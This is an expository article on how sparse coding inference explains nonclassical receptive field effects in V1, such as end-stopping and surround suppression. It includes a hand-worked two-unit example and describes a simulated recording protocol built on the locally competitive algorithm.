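# Nonclassical receptive field effects explained by sparse coding inference

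## Receptive fields, dictionary elements and sparse inference

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first region of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists describe a V1 neuron by its receptive field, which is the part of the visual scene, and the pattern of light within it, that changes how often the neuron fires. This description is useful but incomplete, because many V1 neurons fire less when a bar grows longer or a second pattern joins the first, even though the added light has no effect on its own. This is called a nonclassical receptive field effect. Sparse coding, the theory that the visual cortex represents each image with as few active neurons as possible, offers one explanation. Neurons whose patterns overlap compete to represent the same image, and a neuron's response drops when other neurons represent the image better.

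### The classical receptive field

In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) defined the receptive field of a visual cell as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which one can influence the cell's firing. They recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. They classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells they studied as "simple". A simple cell's field divides into regions where light raises the firing rate and regions where light lowers it, now known as ON and OFF regions. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between ON and OFF regions, so diffuse light over the whole field evokes little or no response. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map of these regions to predict, at least qualitatively, the response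 to a stimulus of any shape.

The regions lie side by side with straight borders, which makes the cell selective for orientation. For cells with a narrow central region, the best stationary stimulus was a slit of light just covering that region, and turning the slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually reduced the response greatly. V1 also contains complex cells, whose responses cannot be predicted from maps made with small spots. Standard sparse coding is a model of simple cells.

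The word "classical" came later. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, use it only for the region where a stimulus shown alone changes the firing rate. A stimulus shown alone in the surround, the area around that region, has no effect, but it can change the response to a stimulus inside the classical field. "Nonclassical effect" often has a wider sense, covering any response that the classical field fails to predict. The wider sense is more useful here because two of the four effects below do not require a surround.

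Most of the experiments use gratings. A sinusoidal grating is a set of parallel light and dark bands whose brightness varies as a sine wave. Its orientation is the angle of the bands, its spatial frequency is how many fit into a given distance, and its phase is their position. Contrast is how far the light bands differ from the dark ones. Doubling it doubles every departure from the mean grey and leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged. In a drifting grating, the phase advances steadily, so the bands move across the field.

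### The linear-nonlinear model

The usual way to turn a receptive field into a prediction is the linear-nonlinear model, which Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, place at the basis of most models of the early visual system. For a single image it reads

r = f(w · x)

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values relative to the mean grey. The filter w is a list of weights, one per pixel, positive in ON regions and negative in OFF regions. The inner product w · x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. The function f converts this sum into a firing rate r. It accounts for the fact that firing rates cannot be negative and that a neuron fires only when its input passes a threshold. Everything that follows depends on w being the same for every image and on f depending only on this neuron's sum, not on the activity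 of other neurons.

Experimenters can recover both parts from recordings. They show many random noise images, average the images that came just before each spike to get w, and plot the predicted sum against the actual firing rate to get f.

A simple cell's measured filter predicts its best orientation and best spatial frequency well, as Carandini and colleagues report, and a suitable f corrects many of the errors in the predicted size of other responses. They also describe a ferret simple cell whose responses to 500 photographs correlated at 0.73 with the prediction of a purely linear field, though that was the best cell in its study. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024) still describes simple cells as well modelled by a linear-nonlinear model, while *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*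 (2019) says the standard models work reasonably well for gratings but not for complex patterns or natural images. These assessments can be partly reconciled, because the model usually identifies what a cell responds to but is much worse at predicting how strongly the cell responds when the image also contains other things. Some of that error arises before the cortex, and Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, traced part of it to two nonlinear mechanisms in the outer retina.

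### Four effects the model misses

To see end-stopping, an experimenter finds the orientation and position at which a bar of light drives a cell best, then lengthens the bar step by step. The response rises as the bar fills the classical receptive field and falls as the ends move beyond it. In the linear-nonlinear model, the extra length lands on pixels whose weight is zero, so w · x and r stop changing, whatever the shape of f. Giving the filter negative weights at its two ends would not solve this, because a dark bar on one end alone would then excite the cell if the input exceeded the threshold, and the original mapping would have counted that end as part of the classical field.

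Surround suppression is a similar observation made with a grating. The experimenter shows a circular patch of grating at the cell's best orientation and spatial frequency and increases the patch's diameter. The response rises to a peak and then declines. The model instead predicts a plateau, because once the patch covers the filter, any further ring of grating again falls on zero weights. Sachdev and colleagues use "suppression" only for a fall in firing rate and keep "inhibition" for one possible cause, the action of inhibitory synapses. A neuron can also fire less because its excitatory input has dropped.

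Cross-orientation suppression happens inside the classical field. The experimenter shows a test grating at the cell's best orientation and then lays a second grating, the mask, over it at right angles, which makes a plaid. The mask alone evokes no response, yet the cell responds less to the plaid than to the test grating alone. For a linear filter the drive from the plaid is simply the sum of two drives:

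w · (test + mask) = w · test + w · mask

If the mask's drive is zero, the plaid and the test should evoke the same response. If the mask has a small drive, too weak to cross the threshold, that drive swings equally far above and below zero as the mask drifts. It could therefore lower the response at some relative positions of the two gratings only by raising it at others. Carandini and colleagues list suppression by stimuli that evoke no response alone among the behaviours that no output nonlinearity explains.

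The last effect is contrast-invariant orientation tuning. The experimenter shows a grating at many orientations, plots the response against the angle, and repeats this at several contrasts. Higher contrast makes the curve taller but hardly changes its width.

A model neuron with a threshold behaves differently. In one example, the drive falls off with angle from the best orientation as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The peak of the curve equals the contrast, with 1 as full contrast, and the response is the amount by which the drive exceeds a threshold of 0.2. At a contrast of 0.25, only the tip of the curve exceeds the threshold, and the response drops to half its peak about 9 degrees from the best orientation. At full contrast, that distance is about 20 degrees. Physiologists call this widening the iceberg effect, because more of the curve rises above the threshold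 as contrast increases.

The case against the linear-nonlinear model is weaker here than in the other three. If f raises the drive to a power instead of cutting it off at a threshold, scaling the contrast multiplies the response at every angle by the same factor, so the tuning width stays exactly constant. Carandini and colleagues draw a nonlinearity of this kind for their basic simple cell, squaring the positive part of the drive. *Power-Law Input-Output Transfer Functions Explain the Contrast-Response and Tuning Properties of Neurons* (2011) also uses a power law, and notes that the orientation tuning curve of a cell's membrane potential is typically about 1.5 times as wide as that of its spikes. Squaring a bell curve narrows it by a factor of about 1.4, so a power slightly above 2 would account for the difference. Contrast invariance is therefore evidence against a filter followed by a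 fixed threshold, but not against every fixed nonlinearity. The evidence for contrast invariance is also stronger in carnivores and rodents than in primates.

### Sparse coding

Sparse coding begins with a population of neurons and an image that they describe together. The model builds the image x from a stock of patterns:

x ≈ Φa

If x has n pixels and the population has m units, Φ is a table of numbers with n rows and m columns. Each column, written φᵢ, is itself a small image, the dictionary element of unit i. The list a holds m coefficients, and aᵢ says how much of element i goes into the reconstruction Φa. Modellers read aᵢ as the firing rate of unit i. Given an image, sparse inference chooses the coefficients that make the following cost as small as possible:

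½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

The first term is half the squared error between image and reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. The sparsity weight λ is positive, and a larger λ reduces activity but worsens the reconstruction. Summing absolute values favours concentrating activity in few units. For example, the coefficient pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length as vectors, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.42. This concentration of activity is sparseness across a population responding to one image, which Sachdev and colleagues distinguish from the "lifetime" sparseness of a single neuron that responds to few of the images presented to it.

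Sparse coding models learn their dictionary elements from images. Olshausen and Field (1996) founded this approach in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*. They cut patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, after filtering the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. Their algorithm alternated between finding the best coefficients for each patch with the dictionary fixed and adjusting the dictionary slightly to reduce the cost function, averaged over many patches. Three penalties, including the absolute value, gave similar results. The 192 elements in their main run started as random numbers. After about 400,000 patches, most had become small, oriented, striped patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells. The match was good but not exact, since the learned elements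 were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. Principal components analysis, an older method that looks for uncorrelated patterns, gives patterns spread over the whole patch, and most of these resemble no known cortical field.

That result concerns the shape of the elements. The nonclassical effects depend on how inference sets the coefficients, and here it is easy to go wrong. A coefficient is not the inner product of the image with the unit's element. If every element has length 1, each unit with a positive coefficient satisfies, at the minimum of the cost,

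aᵢ = φᵢ · x − Σ (φᵢ · φⱼ) aⱼ − λ

where the sum runs over all the other units j. The first quantity on the right, φᵢ · x, is the feedforward drive, which involves only the image and the unit's own element. From it the equation subtracts the activity of every other unit, each weighted by its overlap φᵢ · φⱼ, the inner product of the two elements. (A negative overlap adds to the coefficient instead.) Finally it subtracts the fixed charge λ. Since each unit's coefficient appears in the equations of all the units it overlaps, inference has to settle them together. The same image content can give a unit a large coefficient in one setting and none in another, depending on which other elements fit the rest of the image.

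If no two elements overlapped, the sum would be zero. Each coefficient would then be the drive minus λ, or zero when the drive is too weak, and sparse coding would reduce to a set of linear-nonlinear neurons. All departures from that model come from overlap. An overcomplete dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular and some must overlap. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that overlapping elements make the response deviate from a linear function of the image, and suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists see in simple cells.

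### Three meanings of "receptive field"

Discussions of sparse coding use "receptive field" for three different things. The first is the dictionary element, which is the pattern a unit adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The second is the filter that computes the unit's feedforward drive, which is its input before any competition. These two are easy to confuse in the model above because φᵢ serves as both. Other systems use separate weights for each, including sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to represent their input with a few active units.

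The third meaning is the measured receptive field, the map an experimenter gets by presenting stimuli and recording responses. It is the only one of the three that a physiologist can get by recording a real neuron's spikes. If the experimenter lights one pixel at a time, the feedforward drive of unit i is proportional to the value of φᵢ at that pixel, so a map of the drive would reproduce the dictionary element exactly. But the recorded response is the coefficient, which also depends on λ and on every overlapping unit that the same pixel excites. Olshausen and Field mapped some of their trained units this way in 1996 and found that the maps were very similar to the elements. They attributed the main difference to sparse inference, which makes units more selective. However, small isolated spots are an easy test, and the agreement does not guarantee that a map made with other stimuli would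 look the same, or that the map would predict the response to a long bar or a plaid.

### The claim under test

Olshausen and Field closed their 1996 paper by naming the other response properties of simple cells as a remaining challenge. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) used simulations to test the claim that sparse inference meets much of this challenge, with the four effects appearing in the coefficients without being built in when the dictionary is learned from natural images. The objective contains a reconstruction error and a penalty on activity, but no term for bar length, patch size, the presence of a mask or tuning-curve width.

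The claim would fail if each effect needed its own value of λ or its own specially designed dictionary. It would be uninteresting if thresholding the feedforward drive produced the same effects without competition between units. The claim is about what V1 computes and leaves open which synapses carry out the computation, so evidence that cortical suppression comes from withdrawn excitation instead of inhibition would not by itself refute it. A good match would not prove that V1 performs sparse coding either, because other models, such as those that divide each neuron's drive by the pooled activity of its neighbours, produce several of the same effects.

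## How competition changes a unit's response: an example worked by hand

Two units and four pixels are enough to produce end-stopping. The calculation requires only arithmetic and a test for whether a given set of coefficients minimises the objective function.

### The optimality conditions

Coefficients stand for firing rates, so from here on they cannot be negative, and the penalty is λ times their sum. To represent parts of an image darker than the mean grey, Zhu and Rozell add the negative of every element to the dictionary, so one unit represents a bright bar and another represents the matching dark bar. Every element has length 1.

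Let r = x − Φa be the residual, the part of the image that the reconstruction misses. Raising the coefficient of unit i by a small amount ε adds εφᵢ to the reconstruction and changes the cost by

ε(λ − φᵢ · r) + ½ε²

For small ε the second term is negligible. If φᵢ · r is greater than λ, raising the coefficient lowers the cost, so the coefficients were not yet at the minimum. If φᵢ · r is less than λ, reducing the coefficient lowers the cost, but this is possible only when the coefficient is above zero. At the minimum, therefore,

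φᵢ · r = λ for every active unit

φᵢ · r ≤ λ for every inactive unit

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the version for coefficients of either sign, which uses the absolute value of φᵢ · r, and notes that the conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. They are sufficient because the cost is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Any coefficients that meet the conditions for every unit are therefore a solution, even if they were guessed.

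A unit's remaining drive is its feedforward drive minus the overlap-weighted activity of all the other units. Unlike the residual, it does not subtract the unit's own contribution. An active unit's coefficient equals its remaining drive minus λ, as in the previous section's equation. An inactive unit's remaining drive is at most λ.

### Four bars and two units

The image is a row of four pixels. One unit has a short bar as its element and the other has a long bar:

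φ₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2

φ₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

Their overlap is (1 + 1)/(2√2) = 0.707. The sparsity weight λ is 0.1. The stimulus is a bright bar that starts at the left and grows from one pixel to four.

For each bar, we activate the unit with the larger feedforward drive, compute its coefficient, and check whether the other unit's remaining drive exceeds λ. If it does, both units are active and we solve their two equations together. In *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, Lee, Battle and colleagues use a systematic version of this guess-and-check procedure for large dictionaries. They show that it always reaches the minimum, because each step lowers the objective function and the number of combinations of active units and signs is finite. A network of mutually inhibiting units can reach the same solution without explicit guessing.

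At length 1, where x = (1, 0, 0, 0), the drives are 0.707 for the short-bar unit and 0.5 for the long-bar unit. If only the short-bar unit is active, a₁ = 0.707 − 0.1 = 0.607. The long-bar unit's remaining drive is then 0.5 − 0.707 × 0.607 = 0.071, which is below 0.1, so it stays silent.

For a bar of length 2, x = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the drives are 1.414 for the short-bar unit and 1 for the long-bar unit. If only the short-bar unit is active, a₁ = 1.414 − 0.1 = 1.314. The long-bar unit's remaining drive is then 1 − 0.707 × 1.314 = 0.071, which is below the 0.1 threshold, so it stays silent again.

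*Length 3, x = (1, 1, 1, 0).* The short-bar unit's drive is still 1.414, because the third pixel lies outside its element, but the long-bar unit's drive has risen to 1.5. With the long-bar unit alone, a₂ = 1.4. The short-bar unit's remaining drive is then 1.414 − 0.707 × 1.4 = 0.424, which is above 0.1, so it must be active too. The two equations are

a₁ = 1.314 − 0.707 a₂

a₂ = 1.4 − 0.707 a₁

Substituting the second into the first gives a₁ = 0.324 + 0.5 a₁, so a₁ = 0.65 and a₂ = 0.94.

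For a bar of length 4, x = (1, 1, 1, 1), and the drives are 1.414 for the short-bar unit and 2 for the long-bar unit. If only the long-bar unit is active, a₂ = 1.9. The short-bar unit's remaining drive is then 1.414 − 0.707 × 1.9 = 0.071, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so its response is zero.

| Bar length | Drive of φ₁ | Drive of φ₂ | Competition subtracted from φ₁'s drive | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
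| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0 | 1.90 |

As the bar lengthens, the short-bar unit's response rises, peaks when the bar fills its element, and then falls to zero, a pattern called end-stopping. A linear-nonlinear neuron with the filter φ₁ and a threshold of 0.1 would respond with 0.61, 1.31, 1.31 and 1.31, because its drive stops changing at length 2. The competition keeps growing after that point. Zhu and Rozell saw the same pattern in a unit from their learned dictionary, whose feedforward excitation levelled off with bar length while the inhibition from overlapping units kept increasing.

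The third pixel also behaves like part of a surround. Shown alone, it gives the short-bar unit no drive and the long-bar unit a drive of 0.5. The long-bar unit's response rises to 0.4, and the short-bar unit's stays at zero. An experimenter mapping the short-bar unit with single bright pixels would therefore leave the third pixel out of its classical receptive field, even though adding that pixel to a two-pixel bar halves the unit's response.

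At length 3, the two units together reconstruct the bar as (0.93, 0.93, 0.47, 0.47). The long-bar unit cannot represent the third pixel without also adding light to the other three, so its coefficient is a compromise. The short-bar unit supplies the light still missing from the first two pixels, which takes only half its previous activity.

### The effective filter

While the set of active units stays the same, the solution is a linear function of the image plus a constant. Let S be the active set, Φ_S the dictionary with only the columns of the active units, and a_S their coefficients. The condition for active units, written for all of them at once, is

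Φ_Sᵀ(x − Φ_S a_S) = λ**1**

where **1** is a list of ones and the superscript T swaps rows and columns. Solving for the coefficients gives

a_S = (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹(Φ_Sᵀx − λ**1**)

This is the nonnegative case of a formula in Tibshirani's *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012). Statisticians call this minimisation problem the lasso. The matrix Φ_SᵀΦ_S holds the overlaps between the active elements, with ones on its diagonal. Each row of (Φ_SᵀΦ_S)⁻¹Φ_Sᵀ is the effective filter of one active unit. The term with λ only shifts the response by a constant.

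When the short-bar unit is active alone, the matrix is the single number 1 and the effective filter is φ₁ itself. When both units are active, the matrix and its inverse are

| Overlaps | | Inverse | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 2 | −1.414 |
| 0.707 | 1 | −1.414 | 2 |

The first row of the inverse gives the short-bar unit's effective filter:

2φ₁ − 1.414φ₂ = (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71)

Its coefficient is the inner product of this filter with the image, minus 0.059. For the three-pixel bar that is 0.71 + 0.71 − 0.71 − 0.06 = 0.65, as before. The filter has an inhibitory end zone over the third and fourth pixels, where the dictionary element is zero. The long-bar unit's effective filter is −1.414φ₁ + 2φ₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1), which has no weight on the first two pixels, although its dictionary element covers all four.

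Each active unit's effective filter is the part of its element that the other active elements cannot reproduce, scaled up so that its inner product with that element is 1. The best approximation of φ₁ using only φ₂ is 0.707φ₂. Subtracting it leaves φ₁ − 0.707φ₂ = (0.35, 0.35, −0.35, −0.35), and doubling this gives the filter above. The more two elements overlap, the smaller the remainder and the larger the scaling factor. The factor is 2 for an overlap of 0.707 and would be about 10 for an overlap of 0.95.

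The short-bar unit's filter changes as the two-pixel bar gradually lengthens. While the third pixel's brightness rises from 0 to 0.06, only the short-bar unit is active, and its coefficient stays at 1.31. Then the long-bar unit becomes active, and the short-bar unit's coefficient drops by 0.71 for each unit of added brightness. Once the third pixel reaches its full brightness of 1, brightening the fourth lowers the coefficient at the same rate until the fourth reaches 0.92, when the short-bar unit becomes inactive. The response never jumps, but its slope changes each time a unit becomes active or inactive.

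No single filter therefore describes the short-bar unit. The third pixel has a weight of 0 when the short-bar unit is active alone and −0.71 when both units are active. For inputs near the four-pixel bar, the short-bar unit is silent and the pixel has no influence on it. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, call this a population nonlinearity because each unit's output depends on the whole layer, and contrast it with the pointwise nonlinearity of linear-nonlinear neurons. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, write that receptive fields are simple to define only for linear cells, so it is not obvious what a cell's receptive field is in an overcomplete model.

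The formula requires that no active element be a linear combination of the others, because otherwise the matrix has no inverse. Tibshirani shows that when the dictionary entries are drawn from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one and has no more active units than there are pixels. If the entries are hand-picked or rounded, the solution may not be unique. In one of Tibshirani's examples, with ten elements and five data values, two correct algorithms return different active sets at the same λ. Asking whether a particular unit responds to the stimulus would then be meaningless.

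### Explaining away

The competition between the two units resembles explaining away, a pattern of causal reasoning that Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, describe as confirmation of one cause reducing the need to invoke others. Moreno-Bote and Drugowitsch (2015), in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, give the example of a pavement that is wet in the morning, either from rain or because a gardener watered a nearby park. If each happens independently on one night in ten, and either one always wets the pavement, then the pavement is wet on 19% of mornings. On those mornings, the probability that it rained is 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If we then learn that the gardener watered the park, the probability of rain falls back to 10%. Watering doesn't affect the weather, but it accounts for the wet pavement, which was the only evidence of rain.

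In sparse coding, the image is the observation and the dictionary elements are its possible causes. The equation for an active unit can be rearranged as

aᵢ = φᵢ · (x − Σ φⱼaⱼ) − λ

where the sum runs over the other units. The bracket holds what is left of the image after all the other units have made their contributions. As Moreno-Bote and Drugowitsch point out for their network, a unit's firing rate depends on how well its feature matches this leftover, and if nothing is left the unit does not fire. For the four-pixel bar, the long-bar unit reconstructs 0.95 of every pixel and leaves (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). The inner product of φ₁ with this is 0.071, too little to overcome λ. The first two pixels are as bright as they were in the two-pixel bar, but they are no longer evidence for a short bar.

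The link to probability is exact under certain assumptions. Suppose that images are sums of elements plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel, and that the coefficients are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean s, which makes small values common and large ones rare. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the probability of a set of coefficients, given the image, is then

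−‖x − Φa‖²/(2σ²) − Σ aᵢ/s + constant

Multiplying by −σ² turns this into the sparse coding cost with λ = σ²/s, apart from the constant. Minimising the cost therefore finds the most probable coefficients, and λ should be larger when the noise is stronger or the causes are typically weaker. Unlike the rain example, minimisation gives only the best explanation, without the probabilities of the alternatives. A coefficient of zero means that the best explanation leaves the element out, which does not imply that the element is improbable.

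Wellman and Henrion add that confirming one cause can instead increase belief in another. Something similar can happen in sparse coding when two elements have a negative overlap. Suppose the dictionary also contains the mirror images −φ₁ and −φ₂. The responses to the four bright bars stay the same. But when the stimulus is a single dark pixel in the third position, x = (0, 0, −1, 0), the dark long-bar unit becomes active and wrongly darkens the first two pixels of the reconstruction. The bright short-bar unit then becomes active at 0.37 to cancel this, although its feedforward drive is zero. In this small dictionary, a dark spot beyond the end of the unit's element excites it, just as it would excite a neuron whose fixed filter had negative weights there. Adding the element (0, 0, −1, 0), which matches the stimulus exactly, removes the excitation. A unit's response to a stimulus outside its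 own element can therefore depend on whether the dictionary has a better element for that stimulus.

### What end-stopping requires

The first requirement is that the two elements overlap. If we replace the long-bar element with φ₃ = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, which covers only the right half of the image and is perpendicular to φ₁, the overlap is zero and neither unit's equation contains the other's coefficient. The short-bar unit now responds with 0.61, 1.31, 1.31 and 1.31, and the right-half unit with 0, 0, 0.61 and 1.31. The right-half unit responds to the added light, but the short-bar unit's response levels off as in the linear-nonlinear model. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this holds for any set of perpendicular elements, because the cost function then splits into a separate problem for each unit.

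The second requirement is that the longer bar must increase the drive of an overlapping competitor. A single competitor can silence the unit completely only if it also fits the longer bar better than the unit does. When elements have length 1, the one with the larger drive fits better, because the best reconstruction from one element lowers the squared error by the square of its drive. In the example, the long-bar unit's drive first exceeds the short-bar unit's at bar length 3 and is well above it at length 4. A competitor that fits the longer bar only as well as the unit does partly suppresses the unit. If the competitor is (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2, its overlap with φ₁ is 0.5 and its drive reaches the same 1.41 at length 3. The short-bar unit's coefficient then falls by a third, from 1.31 to 0.88, and stays there at length 4.

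Several competitors can also silence a unit together. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate end-stopping with three striped patches of the same shape, placed end to end so that neighbouring patches overlap. A stimulus identical to the middle patch activates only the middle unit. A longer stimulus, equal to the sum of the two outer patches, activates only the two outer units. Under the optimality conditions, the middle unit is silent for the longer stimulus only when 2g ≤ 1 + h, where g is the middle element's overlap with each outer element and h is the outer elements' overlap with each other. With h near zero, g can be no more than about 0.5. If g is much larger, the middle element resembles the whole stimulus so closely that including it lowers the sparse coding objective, so more overlap does not always mean more suppression.

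The two-unit example depends little on the sparsity penalty. With λ set to zero, the short-bar unit still responds with 0.71, 1.41, 0.71 and 0, because only one set of coefficients minimises the reconstruction error for each bar. The penalty matters when several sets do. With φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ all available, the four-pixel bar can be reconstructed exactly by the long-bar unit alone at 2, by the short-bar and right-half units at 1.41 each, or by any mixture of these two solutions. Without a penalty, all of these are equally good, and the short-bar unit's response could be anything from 0 to 1.41. With λ = 0.1, only the long-bar unit responds to this bar, because the penalty is smaller for a total activity of 2 than for one of 2.83. The right-half unit then stays silent at every bar length, and the other two units have exactly the coefficients in the table of responses. An overcomplete dictionary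 always allows multiple reconstructions like these, since at least one of its elements is a combination of others.

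## Setting up a simulated recording experiment

A dictionary learned from photographs has too many overlapping elements for modellers to calculate its responses by hand, so they test the network as a physiologist tests a piece of cortex. They pick a unit, find the stimulus that drives it best, change that stimulus step by step and record the unit's coefficient. Zhu and Rozell (2010), in *Sparse coding models demonstrate some non-classical receptive field effects*, first reported such experiments with bars and gratings. Their 2013 paper gives the full protocol and adds measurements across a population of units.

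### Training the dictionary

The training photographs first need whitening, a filtering step that evens out the strength of coarse and fine detail. Without it, broad patches of light and dark would dominate the reconstruction error. Whitening also roughly imitates the retina's processing. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical sequence for 137 photographs: subtract each image's mean, divide by its standard deviation, whiten, and rescale to a variance of 0.1. After rescaling, a code with every coefficient at zero has a mean squared error of 0.1, which serves as a baseline.

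Zhu and Rozell used the photographs, whitening filter and learning rule from Olshausen and Field's 1996 study, but trained 1,024 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch has 256 pixels, so the dictionary is four times overcomplete. The elements and their mirror images give 2,048 units. A unit and its mirror image never respond together at the minimum, because the optimality conditions would require φᵢ · r to equal both λ and −λ.

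The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary. Zhu and Rozell expect that a larger dictionary would allow sparser responses and so produce more suppression, but they did not test this.

### Choosing the sparsity weight

Zhu and Rozell used a λ of 0.6 in training and 0.5 in the recordings. These values are not directly comparable because their printed cost function leaves out the ½ in front of the squared error, which has the same effect as halving λ. The 0.6 in training therefore corresponds to 0.3 in the version with the ½, which their recording network minimises. Taken as printed, the equations penalise activity more heavily during the recordings than during training.

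The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the images. Multiplying both the image and λ by 10 only makes every coefficient at the minimum 10 times as large. Cutting λ to a tenth therefore has the same effect on the shape of a tuning curve as raising the contrast of every stimulus tenfold.

The form of the penalty matters too. Rentzeperis and colleagues compared the sum of absolute values with penalties that come closer to counting the active units. For the same reconstruction error, the sum of absolute values needed either more active units or a larger dictionary. In one comparison at equal sparsity, it needed ten times as many units as the best alternative to reconstruct patches equally well. They conclude that V1 is closer to minimising the number of active neurons than their total activity. Zhu and Rozell used the sum of absolute values, and they expect other penalties to change the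 quantitative fit to recordings.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Any solver that reaches the minimum gives the same coefficients, provided the minimum is unique. Zhu and Rozell used a standard convex solver for training because it was faster. For the recordings they wanted a network whose activity unfolds in time, and they chose the locally competitive algorithm, or LCA, which Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen published in 2008. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to a neuron's membrane potential, and an output aᵢ:

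τ duᵢ/dt = φᵢ · x − uᵢ − Σ (φᵢ · φⱼ) aⱼ

aᵢ = uᵢ − λ if uᵢ is above λ, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all the other units. The feedforward drive pushes the state up, the term −uᵢ pulls it back towards zero, and every active unit with a positive overlap pushes it down. A unit below threshold has no influence on the others. The time constant τ sets how fast the state changes. When the states stop changing, uᵢ equals the unit's remaining drive, so aᵢ is the remaining drive minus λ, as the optimality conditions require.

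A computer advances the equations in small steps. With a step of length Δ, each update is

uᵢ ← uᵢ + (Δ/τ) × (φᵢ · x − uᵢ − Σ (φᵢ · φⱼ) aⱼ)

Zhu and Rozell set τ to 12 milliseconds and Δ to 1.2, so each step moves the state a tenth of the way towards its current target. *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus* (2012) applies the same equations to sounds and notes that a different threshold function makes the network minimise a different penalty. The Berkeley thesis *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm* contains a detailed derivation.

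### Selecting units and finding their best stimuli

Of the 1,024 elements, Zhu and Rozell recorded from 72 whose patterns sat well inside the patch. They took each element as the unit's classical receptive field and marked the centre of its ON region by hand. Around that centre they searched for the static circular grating that drove the unit most strongly, over these ranges:

| Property of the grating | Range | Step |
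|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 1 to 16 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| Orientation | 0 to 175 degrees | 5 degrees |
| Spatial frequency | 0.5 to 2 radians per pixel | 0.25 radians per pixel |
| Phase | 0 to 360 degrees | 30 degrees |

The coarsest of these gratings repeats about every 13 pixels and the finest about every 3. Trying every combination would take more than 90,000 runs per unit. Zhu and Rozell split the search into two steps.

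To test end-stopping, they used a bar 2 pixels wide, with the orientation and length of the best grating, and slid it around a 5-pixel neighbourhood to find its best position. They then varied its length from 1 to 16 pixels. They whitened all bars and gratings, as they did the training images. Most had a contrast of 0.3, defined as the difference between the lightest and darkest values.

Bars and gratings are unlike the photographs used to learn the dictionary, so the effects might depend on artificial stimuli. In *A sparse coding model of V1 produces surround suppression effects*, Del Giorno, Zhu and Rozell (2013) therefore repeated the surround suppression test with natural scenes, which physiologists had also begun to use, and again found suppression.

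### Measuring the response

For the static bar stimuli, Zhu and Rozell ran the network for 1,000 steps, or 1.2 seconds of simulated time, and recorded the coefficient.

Most of their other experiments used drifting gratings, as the physiologists had. They simulated the drift as a series of still frames, advancing the phase slightly with each one, and ran the network for 25 steps per frame, equivalent to 30 milliseconds, or about the length of a video frame. At their drift rate of roughly 3 cycles per second, one cycle takes about 11 frames. They didn't reset the network between frames, so its response to one phase of the grating also depends on the phases before it.

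A drifting grating makes a simple cell's response rise and fall once per cycle. Two common summaries of this response are its mean over the cycle and its first harmonic, or F1, which is the amplitude of the part that oscillates at the drift frequency. For each effect, Zhu and Rozell used the same measure as the physiologists had, which was F1 for surround suppression and the mean for orientation tuning.

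Whether responses are measured by their mean or by F1 can change the apparent strength of an effect. If a unit responds as the positive half of a sine wave, its F1 is 1.57 times its mean. If it responds only in a brief burst once per cycle, the ratio is close to 2. Suppose that enlarging a grating halves the mean and also shortens the response from a half-wave to a brief burst. F1 then falls by 36%, so the suppression index is 0.36 by F1 but 0.5 by the mean. A comparison with animal data therefore has to use the same measure as the animal study.

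### What 25 steps leave out

After 25 steps, a unit with no competitors has covered 93% of the distance to its final state. Competition takes longer to settle. When two units with overlap g are both active, the sum of their states approaches its final value with a time constant of τ/(1 + g), and the difference between them with a time constant of τ/(1 − g). The network therefore settles the total activity of two similar units faster than it settles how that activity is divided between them. With an overlap of 0.707, as in the worked example, the time constants are 7 and 41 milliseconds. With an overlap of 0.95, the second is 240 milliseconds.

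The table gives the short-bar unit's response when the LCA runs on the four-pixel example, starting from rest, with λ at 0.1 and Zhu and Rozell's τ and step length.

| Steps | Simulated time | Response to 2-pixel bar | Response to 4-pixel bar | Suppression index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 ms | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 60 ms | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
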